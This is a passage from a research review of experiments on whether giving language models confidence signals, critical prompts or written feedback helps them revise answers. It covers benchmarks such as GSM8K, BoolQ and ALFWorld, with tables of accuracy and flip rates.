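The main experiment tested GPT-4, Mistral-Medium and two versions of GPT-3.5 on five tasks: two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), questions that require combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA), yes/no questions about sports, and joining the last letters of names. The table shows average accuracy across the five tasks.

| Model | Initial answer | Critical prompt | If-or-Else prompt | If-or-Else with decision step |
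|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

With the decision step, accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of model and test. Most of the gains were small, with a median of 1.2 points and 16 of the 20 below three points. Without the decision step, two combinations lost accuracy. The advantage over the critical prompt was much larger, at 4 to 18 points on average, but mostly because the critical prompt lowered accuracy.

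The largest gain was 9.3 points, for the June version of GPT-3.5 on the last-letter task. This gain is poor evidence that confidence helps, because the critical prompt, which encouraged doubt, also raised the same model's score on the same task. The score rose from 68.0% to 76.0%, slightly more than it did with the If-or-Else prompt before the decision step. The HotpotQA test had only 100 questions, so its gains of one or two points amount to one or two answers.

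The decision step accounts for a good part of the improvement. For the November version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the If-or-Else prompt alone raised accuracy from 80.1% to 80.9%, and adding the decision step raised it to 82.3%. Always picking the better of the two answers would have given 83.6%. The decision step does not depend on the confidence condition, so it could follow any revision prompt, including a neutral one.

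Another weakness is that Li and colleagues ran the two methods separately, so the initial answers differed slightly even with the randomness setting at zero. They multiplied each critical-prompt score by the ratio of the two initial accuracies to make the starting accuracies equal, but this cannot show what the two prompts would have done to the same answers.

### Consulting confidence or dropping the accusation

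Unlike the critical prompt, the If-or-Else prompt mentions confidence and does not imply that the answer is wrong. Either difference could explain the better results.

The flip counts seem at first to favour telling the model to keep an answer it is confident in. With the critical prompt, the November version of GPT-3.5 made harmful flips on 6.9% of all GSM8K questions and recoveries on 4.1%. With the If-or-Else prompt, before the decision step, these figures were 2.7% and 3.5%. Harmful flips fell by 61% and recoveries by only 15%, the kind of selectivity a useful confidence signal should produce.

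However, Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results, described earlier, show nearly the same pattern without mention of confidence. Repeating the question gave a harm rate 63% lower than asking "Are you sure?", and a recovery rate only 6% lower. The table gives both comparisons as rates, calculated from GPT-3.5's initial accuracy of 80.1%.

| Model | Revision prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
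| GPT-3.5 | Critical | 8.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | If-or-Else | 3.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | "Are you sure?" | 22.3% | 47.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Question repeated | 8.3% | 44.9% |

Removing an expression of doubt is therefore enough to prevent many harmful flips while preserving most recoveries, at least on this test. Encouraging the model to keep its answer did not help further. Yang and colleagues' reassuring prompt lowered the harm rate to 6.5% but also cut the recovery rate to 32.9%. Their figures imply a final accuracy of 75.9%, against 78.1% when they repeated the question. Repeating the question also beat reassurance on BoolQ and MMLU, by one to two points. This is not a direct test of the If-or-Else prompt, because the reassurance was unconditional, whereas If-or-Else lets the model decide that it is unsure.

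Li and colleagues also varied the wording of their own prompt, using the June version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The standard If-or-Else prompt raised accuracy from 74.9% to 77.1%. When they inserted "find your problems" before the instruction to update, accuracy rose only to 75.9%. About half the gain disappeared even though the prompt kept the confidence condition, which supports the view that implied criticism harms revision.

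Two smaller changes to the prompt's wording make it harder to attribute the gain to confidence. Removing "very" from "very confident" lowered accuracy to 76.4%, and adding "please" raised it to 77.9%. Only the first change alters how confident the model has to be, yet adding "please" had about as large an effect. Each of the three differences is between 9 and 16 questions out of 1,319, so they could be due to chance.

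Accuracy fell much more, to 68.4%, when the model had to rephrase the revision instruction before following it. That is well below the accuracy of the initial answers. In the published example, the model rewrote the instruction as a request to assess the response critically and identify its deficiencies, and left out the option of keeping a confident answer.

### How mild a request has to be

Even a polite question can lead a model to abandon correct answers. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had models answer yes/no questions from BoolQ, then prompted them with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for all seven models. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 changed 34.0% and GPT-4o 11.3%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, still changed 13.2%.

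To see why, Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured the correct answer at each of its layers. "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced similar curves, with an average divergence of 0.0186, where zero means identical. They conclude that the model treats the question much like a denial. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they had also compared a reassuring prompt, since any two short follow-ups might produce similar curves.

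They also removed parts of the input one at a time to see which most influenced the final answer. The revision request tended to matter more than the original question when a model abandoned a correct answer, and less when it kept the answer. One remedy they propose is to repeat the question after the revision request, which fits the good results Yang and colleagues got from repetition.

The best-controlled comparison of wordings is Zhang's 2026 experiment on BoolQ, in which 11 models revised the same initial answers under five instructions. The neutral instruction asks the model to check its answer for internal consistency. Two "stay" instructions encourage it to keep its answer, one more forcefully than the other, and two "switch" instructions encourage it to abandon the answer if its earlier reasoning has any plausible weakness. The more forceful switch instructions added more harmful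 flips than recoveries, but all five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least.

The stay instructions did worse than the neutral one, which is surprising because a model that kept every answer would lose nothing. The differences may be noise, since Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for the individual instructions. BoolQ is also an unfavourable test for any revision prompt, since many models start close to or above their break-even accuracy.

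None of the five instructions makes the decision depend on the model's confidence. The closest is the neutral one, which tells the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicts it. It has the same structure as the If-or-Else prompt, but its condition is about evidence the model can look up in the text. Average accuracy still fell. Zhang's results therefore show that a cautious condition does not guarantee a gain, but not whether a condition based on confidence would do better.

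### Later tests of the prompt

The 2024 scores come from models that are now obsolete, and the harm from critical prompts may not carry over to newer ones. Stav and colleagues used the three-step design of Huang and colleagues on difficult reasoning and expert exam questions, with an explicit critique between the initial and revised answers. When they pooled the results of their five newer models, revision raised accuracy on every benchmark, so asking for a critique is evidently not harmful in itself.

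Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested the If-or-Else procedure directly. They could not repeat the original experiment because OpenAI retired the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so they ran the prompts from the released code on two newer open models, using 400 GSM8K problems. The released code has "confident" where the published prompt has "very confident". In the original experiment, accuracy rose by 2.2 points after the If-or-Else prompt and by another 1.4 after the decision step.

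| Model | Initial answer | If-or-Else prompt | With decision step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024 experiment) | 74.9% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Neither new model improved. To find out why, Chen and colleagues separated the questions on which the program could read both answers from those on which it could read only one. When both were readable, the procedure changed overall accuracy by 0.0 points for the smaller model and +0.5 points for the larger. The net losses came from answers that became unreadable after revision. Qwen models often use ## for headings, and the procedure also uses ## to mark the final answer.

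The same fault can create gains. If the program could not read a correct first answer, a readable second answer looks like a recovery. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B three differently worded review prompts on MMLU. The measured effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 11.0, but changes between readable answers never accounted for more than half a point. The prompt that produced the loss asked the model to work through every option again, and its longer responses more often ran out of space before reaching an answer. The second prompt in the 2024 experiments repeated the formatting instruction, so formatting could have produced gains of one to three points there too.

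Chen and colleagues' standard review prompt is also close to the missing control for the confidence condition. It is an instruction to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep the answer, with no mention of confidence. On GSM8K, the change in accuracy from readable answers was −0.3 points for Qwen3.5-4B and +0.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, almost the same as with the If-or-Else prompt. The comparison is not exact because the two runs marked final answers differently. But both models rarely changed a readable answer under the standard prompt, so a confidence condition would have had few harmful flips to prevent.

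## Showing the model a confidence number

The If-or-Else prompt leaves the model to judge its own confidence, while scalar feedback gives it a confidence score in the prompt. The score may contain information that the model can't express when asked how sure it is, but the model still has to use that information.

### A test on audio questions

In the most direct test, Grace and Wang gave audio-language models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers. Each prompt contained the original question, the previous answer and one score, shown alone, with a calibrated summary, or with thirty worked examples. Numerical feedback lowered accuracy by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by up to 23.6 points when the models reasoned before revising.

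The better scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The first-token probability, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.740. When Grace and Wang asked the models whether the recording supported their answer, the models' judgements mostly failed to make this distinction, with an average AUROC of only 0.596 on four of the five question sets. Grace and Wang conclude that the models do not reliably use their own uncertainty for self-correction.

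The losses imply that the models changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 57.7%. If the feedback runs started at that accuracy, a loss of 10.4 points means the models lost at least 18% of their correct answers, and a loss of 23.6 points means at least 41%. The true percentages would be higher if the models also corrected some errors.

However, Grace and Wang describe the experiment in a single paragraph. They do not give flip counts or say which models and scores produced which loss. The most serious gap is that they report no control in which the model is asked again without a score, because a request to revise can lower accuracy by a similar amount on its own. In Zhang's audit, a revision prompt with no score lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ by 8.5 points. At the flip rates Hu and Qu measured after a plain request to double-check,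 a model with 57.7% accuracy would lose about 2.7 points. Judging by these two cases, asking again could account for between a quarter and most of the smaller audio losses.

Formatting could explain part of the larger differences. Grace and Wang's standard prompt required the option letter first. A model that reasons before answering has to put the letter later, where a program may miss it or a length limit may cut it off, as happened in Chen and colleagues' tests. It is unclear from the published account whether this happened with the audio models.

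### Planting a number in a solution

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, ran the closest test on text models. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solution, located the first wrong step. Theron cut the solution off there, set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each version. Theron also inserted 95% and 10% at matching points in solutions without errors. The test used only problems that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others.

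The table shows how often the continuation reached the correct final answer.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Right step, 95% | Right step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Showing a low confidence number helped every model recover from wrong steps, but it made them all abandon some correct work. The effects were usually larger when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the second percentage was below 50%. With this instruction and a rating of 10%, Qwen recovered from 38.0% of wrong steps, but only 53.4% of Llama's correct solutions still ended correctly.

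The models hardly seem to have checked whether the doubt was justified. With the rule in place, a rating of 10% led Llama to backtrack in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. (Theron detected backtracking by searching for words such as "wait" and "mistake", so these figures are approximate.)

Models are similarly undiscriminating when they decide whether to ask for help. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or its negation into the reasoning of nine open models, which then chose between answering and calling a tool. Models called the tool more often after the statement of doubt than after the statement of confidence, by a median of 20.6 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, meaning that it called the tool on a question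 it would have got wrong alone or answered one it would have got right. That is two points better than choosing at random which decisions to change.

So the audio models probably did not simply ignore their scores. A model can respond strongly to a confidence message and still gain little if it responds the same way whether its answer is right or wrong. This is an inference, because Theron planted numbers in unfinished solutions and chose them without measuring the model's confidence, while Saxena and Upadhyay used sentences instead of numbers and did not study revision.

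### Why a number may fail

A confidence score means little without a base rate. One of Grace and Wang's scores is the entropy of the first token's probability distribution divided by its maximum possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the model is evenly split between two answers. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum is 11.9, and the score is 0.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, that looks like near certainty, even though the two answers are equally likely. The actual average scores on the five question sets were between 0.05 and 0.07, while the models answered about 42% of the questions wrongly.

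The calibrated summary and the worked examples were presumably meant to supply this background, but accuracy fell anyway, so a missing base rate can't be the whole explanation. With a gate, the model doesn't have to interpret the confidence number, but accuracy can still fall. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) found in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* that regenerating code when uncertainty was high lowered accuracy in five of six configurations.

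Theron's results weakly suggest that a confidence number's effect depends on the ratings a model usually gives. Phi-4 almost always rated its steps at 100%. When Theron changed the ratings at a wrong step to 95%, the share of continuations with backtracking rose from 0.5% to 20.5%, so even a high number may have signaled doubt. But Mistral also rated nearly everything above 99%, and the same change had no effect on it. The Phi-4 figures come from only 25 unfinished solutions.

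A confidence number also doesn't identify the error. Theron compared the 10% rating with a sentence saying that the latest step seemed to contain an error. Without the re-examination rule, the sentence worked better for all four models, raising recovery to 37.0% for Qwen, 35.2% for Llama, 13.3% for Mistral and 43.0% for Phi-4. With the rule, recovery using the number was within about four points of recovery using the sentence for every model except Mistral. So the number worked less well partly because the models had no instruction about what to do with it. Neither message explained what was wrong with the step. Some systems add an explanation. For example, the reflection prompt in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the model its earlier confidence and the concerns it mentioned.

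A confidence number also doesn't supply a better answer. A model told that its confidence in Monroe was 0.2 must still come up with Jefferson. Even with the sentence about an error, the models failed to fix most of Theron's wrong solutions, although they could sometimes solve those problems. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that stated confidence did not predict how good a correction would be in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

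Finally, the model may treat the score as a request to change its answer. When the prompt gives only a number, this is conjecture, because the audio losses are equally consistent with the other explanations. Many prompts explicitly ask for a change, which makes the effect of the confidence message hard to isolate. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), for example, follows "Your confidence score is low" with an instruction to explore a different approach. If the answer then changes, the instruction may be the only cause.

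Text may also be a poor way to give a model a confidence score. *DebUnc* (2024) had several models debate a question and compared two ways of sharing each model's confidence, writing it in the prompt and adjusting how much attention the other models gave its messages. Adjusting attention worked better. But the experiment was about trust in other models' answers, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods for a model revising its own.

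### The shuffled-score experiment

Four runs on the same stored initial answers would separate most of these possibilities:

- **No revision.** The initial answers stand.
- **Revision without a score.** This is the re-ask control.
- **Revision with the true score.**
- **Revision with a shuffled score.** Each question receives the score of another question, drawn at random from the same model and test.

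The difference between the first two runs is the effect of asking again. The difference between the runs with shuffled scores and no scores is the effect of having a number in the prompt. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but breaks their link to the answers, so the difference between the runs with true and shuffled scores is the effect of the information in the scores. No published study appears to have run all four. Theron had no run without percentages and none with shuffled percentages.

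Theron's recovery and retention rates can still show roughly what to expect. Suppose that half of the solutions contain an error and that the score is either 95% or 10%. A score with an AUROC of 0.74 could give 10% to 74% of the wrong solutions and 26% of the right ones. A shuffled version would give 10% to half of each. Applying the rates in the earlier table gives these accuracies:

| Model | Always 95% | Shuffled score | Score with AUROC 0.74 | Perfect score |
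|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 45.5% | 48.3% | 51.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 47.9% | 49.0% | 53.9% | 59.2% |

Shuffled scores raise accuracy slightly for Qwen and Phi-4 even though they contain no information about which solutions are wrong. Theron's break-even formula explains why. A low number pays off when the share of wrong solutions among those that receive it exceeds:

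break-even precision = loss on right solutions / (gain on wrong solutions + loss on right solutions)

The required share of wrong solutions is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. In the example, half of the solutions that randomly receive a low number are wrong, which is enough for Qwen and Phi-4 but not for Llama or Mistral. Without the shuffled run, an experimenter would wrongly attribute gains from doubt in general to the information in the score.

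Here, showing the model a score with an AUROC of 0.74 raised results by 1 to 5 points compared with showing it shuffled scores. If the audio models benefited by a similar amount, a large loss from the request to revise would have hidden this gain. The audio experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure did harm, but not that the models gained nothing from the score.

Detecting effects this small requires a large test. If 10% of the questions come out differently with the true and shuffled scores, a test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment should also report harmful flips, recoveries and unreadable answers separately.

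When the score is verbalised confidence, the model should state it in all four runs, because stating it can change the model's later behaviour. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked models to give a confidence score with each answer and then tried to talk them out of their answers. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the models resisted less than when they gave no scores. Feeding back a number that never varies is also of little use. Theron's models gave their own wrong steps an average confidence of 95% or more, so a prompt with their unaltered ratings would have shown high confidence for nearly every mistake.

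### Carrying confidence through several rounds

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, tested a Self-Critique prompt meant mainly to improve calibration. In each round, the prompt repeats the question and shows all the model's previous responses, each ending in an answer and a confidence percentage. The model has to look for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning, then give a new answer and percentage. The researchers ran four models through five rounds on six sets of questions.

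Accuracy did not improve notably. On average, calibration and ranking improved slightly in mathematics but got worse on factual questions. The table gives before-and-after results for two models on yes/no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), multiple-choice factual questions (ComparisonQA) and altered competition mathematics problems (MATH-Perturb).

| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE |
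|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 |

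ECE rose in all six rows, but by only 0.001 in two of them. The accuracy changes are small. The StrategyQA percentages are consistent with a test of 229 questions, so Qwen's loss of 2.2 points would be five answers. When the prompt asked for uncertainty about the question instead of confidence in the answer, accuracy rose in four of the same six combinations. Together, the accuracy changes look mostly like noise.

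These losses are far smaller than those of the audio models, so a confidence number in the prompt doesn't always do serious damage. But Zong and colleagues did not run the loop without the percentages, so the number's own effect is unknown. On MATH-Perturb, the DeepSeek model's stated confidence was misleading. Its AUROC was 0.274, which means it was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

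Because prompting did so little, Zong and colleagues turned to training. In their CritiCal method, GPT-4o receives the correct answer and writes a critique explaining whether the smaller model's confidence was too high or too low. The smaller model then learns to produce such critiques from the question, its response and its stated confidence. After training on 2,000 StrategyQA questions, Qwen's accuracy on that test rose from 65.1% to 69.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.179. Training only on target confidence numbers, 80% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, gave an accuracy of 66.4% and an ECE of 0.193. The critique-trained model also improved on MATH-Perturb, from 37.8% to 42.2%, without training on mathematics. The model seems to have learned more from explanations than from numbers, but the explanations came from a stronger model with access to the answers.

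### How confidence drifts

A confidence score that is informative after the first answer may mean something different after the fifth. In the Self-Critique loop, Llama became less confident over the rounds, Qwen became more confident, and the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly stayed steady.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that models drifted towards overconfidence as they revised their answers. They had Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model answer MMLU questions, then comment on and revise their answers over several rounds, and computed confidence from the models' token probabilities. Expected calibration error tended to rise, and high-confidence answers were less often correct by the fifth round than at the start. The models never saw these confidence values, so repeated revision can distort confidence even without it being fed back. Both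 models are small and were badly calibrated from the outset, which limits how far the result generalises.

Growing certainty is sometimes justified. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) studied repeated revision to remove social bias and other moral failings from answers. Uncertainty fell from round to round there too, but calibration improved. The two findings are compatible because calibration depends on whether accuracy rises along with confidence. If average confidence rises from 70% to 90% while accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the gap between them closes. If accuracy stays at 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30.

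The scores can be recalibrated, but the timing matters. Huang, Li and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. In their abstract they recommend recalibrating in every round, but in their conclusion they favour doing it once, after the last round, and their results support this. Recalibrating only at the start left the calibration error high, since later revisions shifted the confidence again. Waiting until the end gave the lowest error, but a score corrected then can't guide any of the revisions.

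## Telling the model what it was unsure about

The audio models received uncertainty scores, and Theron's models received planted numbers or a general warning of an error, but none received a description of what it was unsure about. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Salesforce researchers built a system around such descriptions.

### An agent that writes down its doubts

The system is for agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Early mistakes are harmful because they stay in the agent's prompt and influence later choices.

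After each action, the agent must state its confidence from 0 to 1 and explain it. The explanation should cover the reasons for confidence, the reasons for doubt, what information may be missing and which other actions the agent considered. The system uses these statements in two ways.

One way to feed confidence back is through the agent's memory. A standard agent's prompt contains its past observations and actions, and here it also contains its past confidence scores and explanations. If the agent wrote three steps ago that it couldn't see the lamp it needed, it can still read that remark, though no rule forces it to act on it.

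The other is reflection. If confidence falls below a threshold, 0.85 by default, the program discards the proposed action before it reaches the environment. It then sends a reflection prompt containing the confidence score, the stated concerns, the full context and the discarded response. The prompt also instructs the model to reconsider, address the concerns and give a new action, score and explanation. If confidence is at or above the threshold, the action goes ahead.

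The program samples three responses to the reflection prompt, and each can go through up to three rounds if its confidence stays low. It then scores every proposed action a:

S(a) = (sum of the confidence scores of the samples that chose a) / 3

Suppose two of the three sampled actions are to go to a shelf, with confidence 0.7 and 0.6, and the third is to examine a desk, with confidence 0.9. The shelf scores 0.43 and the desk 0.30, so the agent goes to the shelf. The discarded action is not a candidate, so if it was correct, the agent can still take it only if it is sampled again.

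In one published example from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the agent had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk but no lamp, and after looking around it proposed to look again, with confidence 0.80. It explained that the lamp was missing and that another look was unlikely to help. The three actions it then sampled were to examine the desk, go to a side table and go to a shelf. It chose the shelf, found the lamp and finished within ten steps. The standard agent kept picking up the bowl and putting it down until it reached the 50-step limit.

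The concerns can also shape longer tasks. In a research task on spending by elderly people in Japan, the agent first planned four searches, with a confidence of 0.88, below the stricter threshold of 0.95. Its listed concerns were that it had not targeted official population statistics and that its search on spending was too broad. The revised plan had nine searches, including one for official projections and separate ones for clothing, food, housing and transport, changes that the score alone could not have suggested.

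### Success rates on two benchmarks

The researchers tested the system on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a request. They compared it with a standard agent and several other methods, including plain self-reflection and sampling. In plain self-reflection, the agent checks every action without any stated concerns. Sampling takes a majority vote among six proposed actions at every step.

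| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Plain self-reflection | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Sampling | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflection accounts for most of the improvement. Memory alone added three successful tasks on each benchmark, while reflection alone added 13. Together they added 15 on ALFWorld and 19 on WebShop.

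Sampling, which gives the agent no information about its confidence, produced more than half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The full system's lead over sampling is about seven or eight tasks out of 140 on each benchmark, which is small enough to be due to chance.

On open-ended research, the benefit was smaller. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system's reports scored 51.97 out of 100, against 50.62 for the same research framework without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports.

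### Repaired failures and lost successes

According to the main text, the system corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures on ALFWorld and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Those figures can't be right as described. With a starting success rate of 63.6%, they would produce a gain of about 2.9 points (0.364 × 14.3 − 0.636 × 3.6), but the actual gain was 10.7.

The appendix resolves the discrepancy. It divides all 140 tasks into four groups:

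| Outcome | Share of all tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeeded | 60.0% | 84 |
| Only the new system succeeded | 14.3% | 20 |
| Only the standard agent succeeded | 3.6% | 5 |
| Both agents failed | 22.1% | 31 |

The standard agent therefore failed on 51 tasks and succeeded on 89. The new system succeeded on 20 of the 51, an implied recovery rate of 39%, and failed on 5 of the 89, an implied harm rate of 6%. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is about 87%. A split of 20 to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 on a sign test).

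These rates aren't quite comparable with those for revised answers. The two agents worked through each task separately, with different prompts, so even without any reflection, one would probably have solved some tasks that the other failed. A closer comparison would run the standard agent up to the first doubtful step, then continue from there both with and without reflection.

The five losses came mainly from agents abandoning a correct action. In one case, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. Its reflection raised the possibility that the object was a pencil, and it left to search a drawer and ran out of steps. The researchers suggest that an agent sometimes treats the request to reflect as a sign that it was wrong. The phrase "a better response" in the request may encourage this, much as the critical prompts in earlier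 experiments implied that the answer had a fault.

Confidence also rose more, on average, in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs usually began above 0.9 and had little room to rise. But in some failed runs, the agent began at about 0.5, invented a plausible solution while reflecting and then reported 0.9. Across the thresholds the researchers tested, confidence increased after more than 90% of reflections, so an increase is weak evidence that the agent had resolved its doubts.

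The calibration results are consistent with this. On ALFWorld, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the agent's final confidence was 0.306 for the standard agent and 0.109 with memory alone. Adding reflection to memory raised it to 0.174, although the agent completed more tasks. Remembering past doubts seems to have kept the agent's confidence closer to its actual success rate, and reflection partly undid this.

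### What else changed with the explanation

Unlike plain self-reflection, the full system gives the agent an explanation of its doubts, reflects only when confidence is low, draws three new samples and lets each go through several rounds. Any of these differences could have raised the success rate. The comparison with sampling removes some of the ambiguity, but the sampling method had neither a confidence threshold nor a reflection prompt.

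The researchers argue in the appendix that explanations are necessary because a bare score can trigger a revision without showing what to fix. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Their prompts include a version of the memory that keeps only the scores, which would have allowed a comparison, but they report memory results only from the version with explanations.

Some of the gain may also come from doubt prompting an agent to explore its environment, which is useful but is not intrinsic self-correction. An agent that isn't sure where the lamp is can go and look, and what it sees is new evidence, whereas a model without a search tool can't check whether Monroe was the third president.

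Explanations can also serve as ordinary notes. "I see a bowl, but I do not see the desklamp" records facts about the room as well as doubt. When the researchers cut the visible history to a single step, the full system still beat the standard agent by five points. They credit this gain to the stored confidence and explanations, but a plain summary of what the agent had seen might have helped just as much.

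A direct test would start from the same low-confidence actions, keep the threshold, number of samples and instructions fixed, and vary only the description of the doubt. The agent would see no description, a number, its own concerns, or concerns from an unrelated step. The last version plays the same role as the shuffled score.

### Confidence, important words and comments

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, compared several kinds of feedback on a task other than question answering. Their method, iFlip, has a language model make small edits to a text until a separate classifier labels the text differently. For example, the model might edit a positive film review until the classifier labels it negative. If an edit fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, and the loop stops at the first success.

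The feedback took one of four forms:

- the classifier's confidence in its current label
- the words that most influenced the classifier, a method known as feature attribution
- comments the language model wrote about its own edit
- a combination of all three.

Averaged over three language models and four editing tasks, combining comments with confidence changed the label in 78.2% of cases, compared with 77.8% for comments alone and 75.8% for confidence alone. The four methods of finding influential words averaged between 73% and 75%. Comments beat confidence by only two points and took longer to produce. But for the smallest model, OLMo2-7B, confidence beat comments on three of the four tasks.

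OLMo2-7B also went through two control runs, one with no feedback and one that presented randomly chosen words as the important ones.

| Feedback to OLMo2-7B | Average share of labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Random words | 80.0% |
| Model's own comments | 78.2% |
| Classifier's confidence | 80.9% |

Random words as feedback improved the answers almost as much as the model's confidence did, and more than the model's own comments did. Confidence was clearly better than random words on only one of the four tasks. It is unclear exactly why random words helped, but the feedback may simply have pushed the model to try a different edit.

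Wang and colleagues did not measure answer accuracy, and the confidence came from the classifier, not from the model making the edits. An outside check also stopped the loop early so that the model could not undo a successful edit. When they removed this early stop, later rounds undid some successful edits.

### A verdict compared with a diagnosis

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of a simple signal with a detailed one, using mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. It introduces a form of reinforcement learning in which a model receives written feedback on problems it has repeatedly failed. After training, the researchers gave each model one chance to revise with different kinds of feedback from GPT-4o.

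Verdict-only feedback showed whether the answer was right. Full feedback identified the earliest mistake, traced its consequences and suggested steps to fix it, without revealing the final answer. Two harmful versions were also used, one with corrupted diagnoses and one with comments based on the opposite verdict. The table gives average accuracy across eight tests. GRPO is a standard training method that uses no written feedback, and Critique-GRPO is a variant that does.

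| Model and training | No feedback | Verdict only | Full feedback | Corrupted diagnosis | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.6% | 41.4% | 43.8% | – | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 43.2% | 46.7% | – | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL | 46.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 61.2% | 62.7% | 64.8% | – | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Critique-GRPO | 63.7% | 63.9% | 67.1% | – | 60.9% |
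| Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL | 68.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 67.0% | 66.2% |

A correct verdict on whether the answer was right raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and full feedback raised it by 3.4 to 5.5. A correct verdict is better than any real confidence score, because it amounts to a score with perfect ranking and calibration, always 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Even so, it helped these models much less than a description of the mistake did. Full feedback also helped the GRPO models more than a verdict did, so its advantage doesn't depend on having practised with written feedback.

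However, the comparison overstates how much detailed feedback would help a model reviewing its own work. GPT-4o was probably better at many of these problems than the models it advised, and its suggested steps could supply knowledge they lacked. The gains were also uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with MulFeRL, more than a third of the total improvement came from one test, TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems from university-level subjects.

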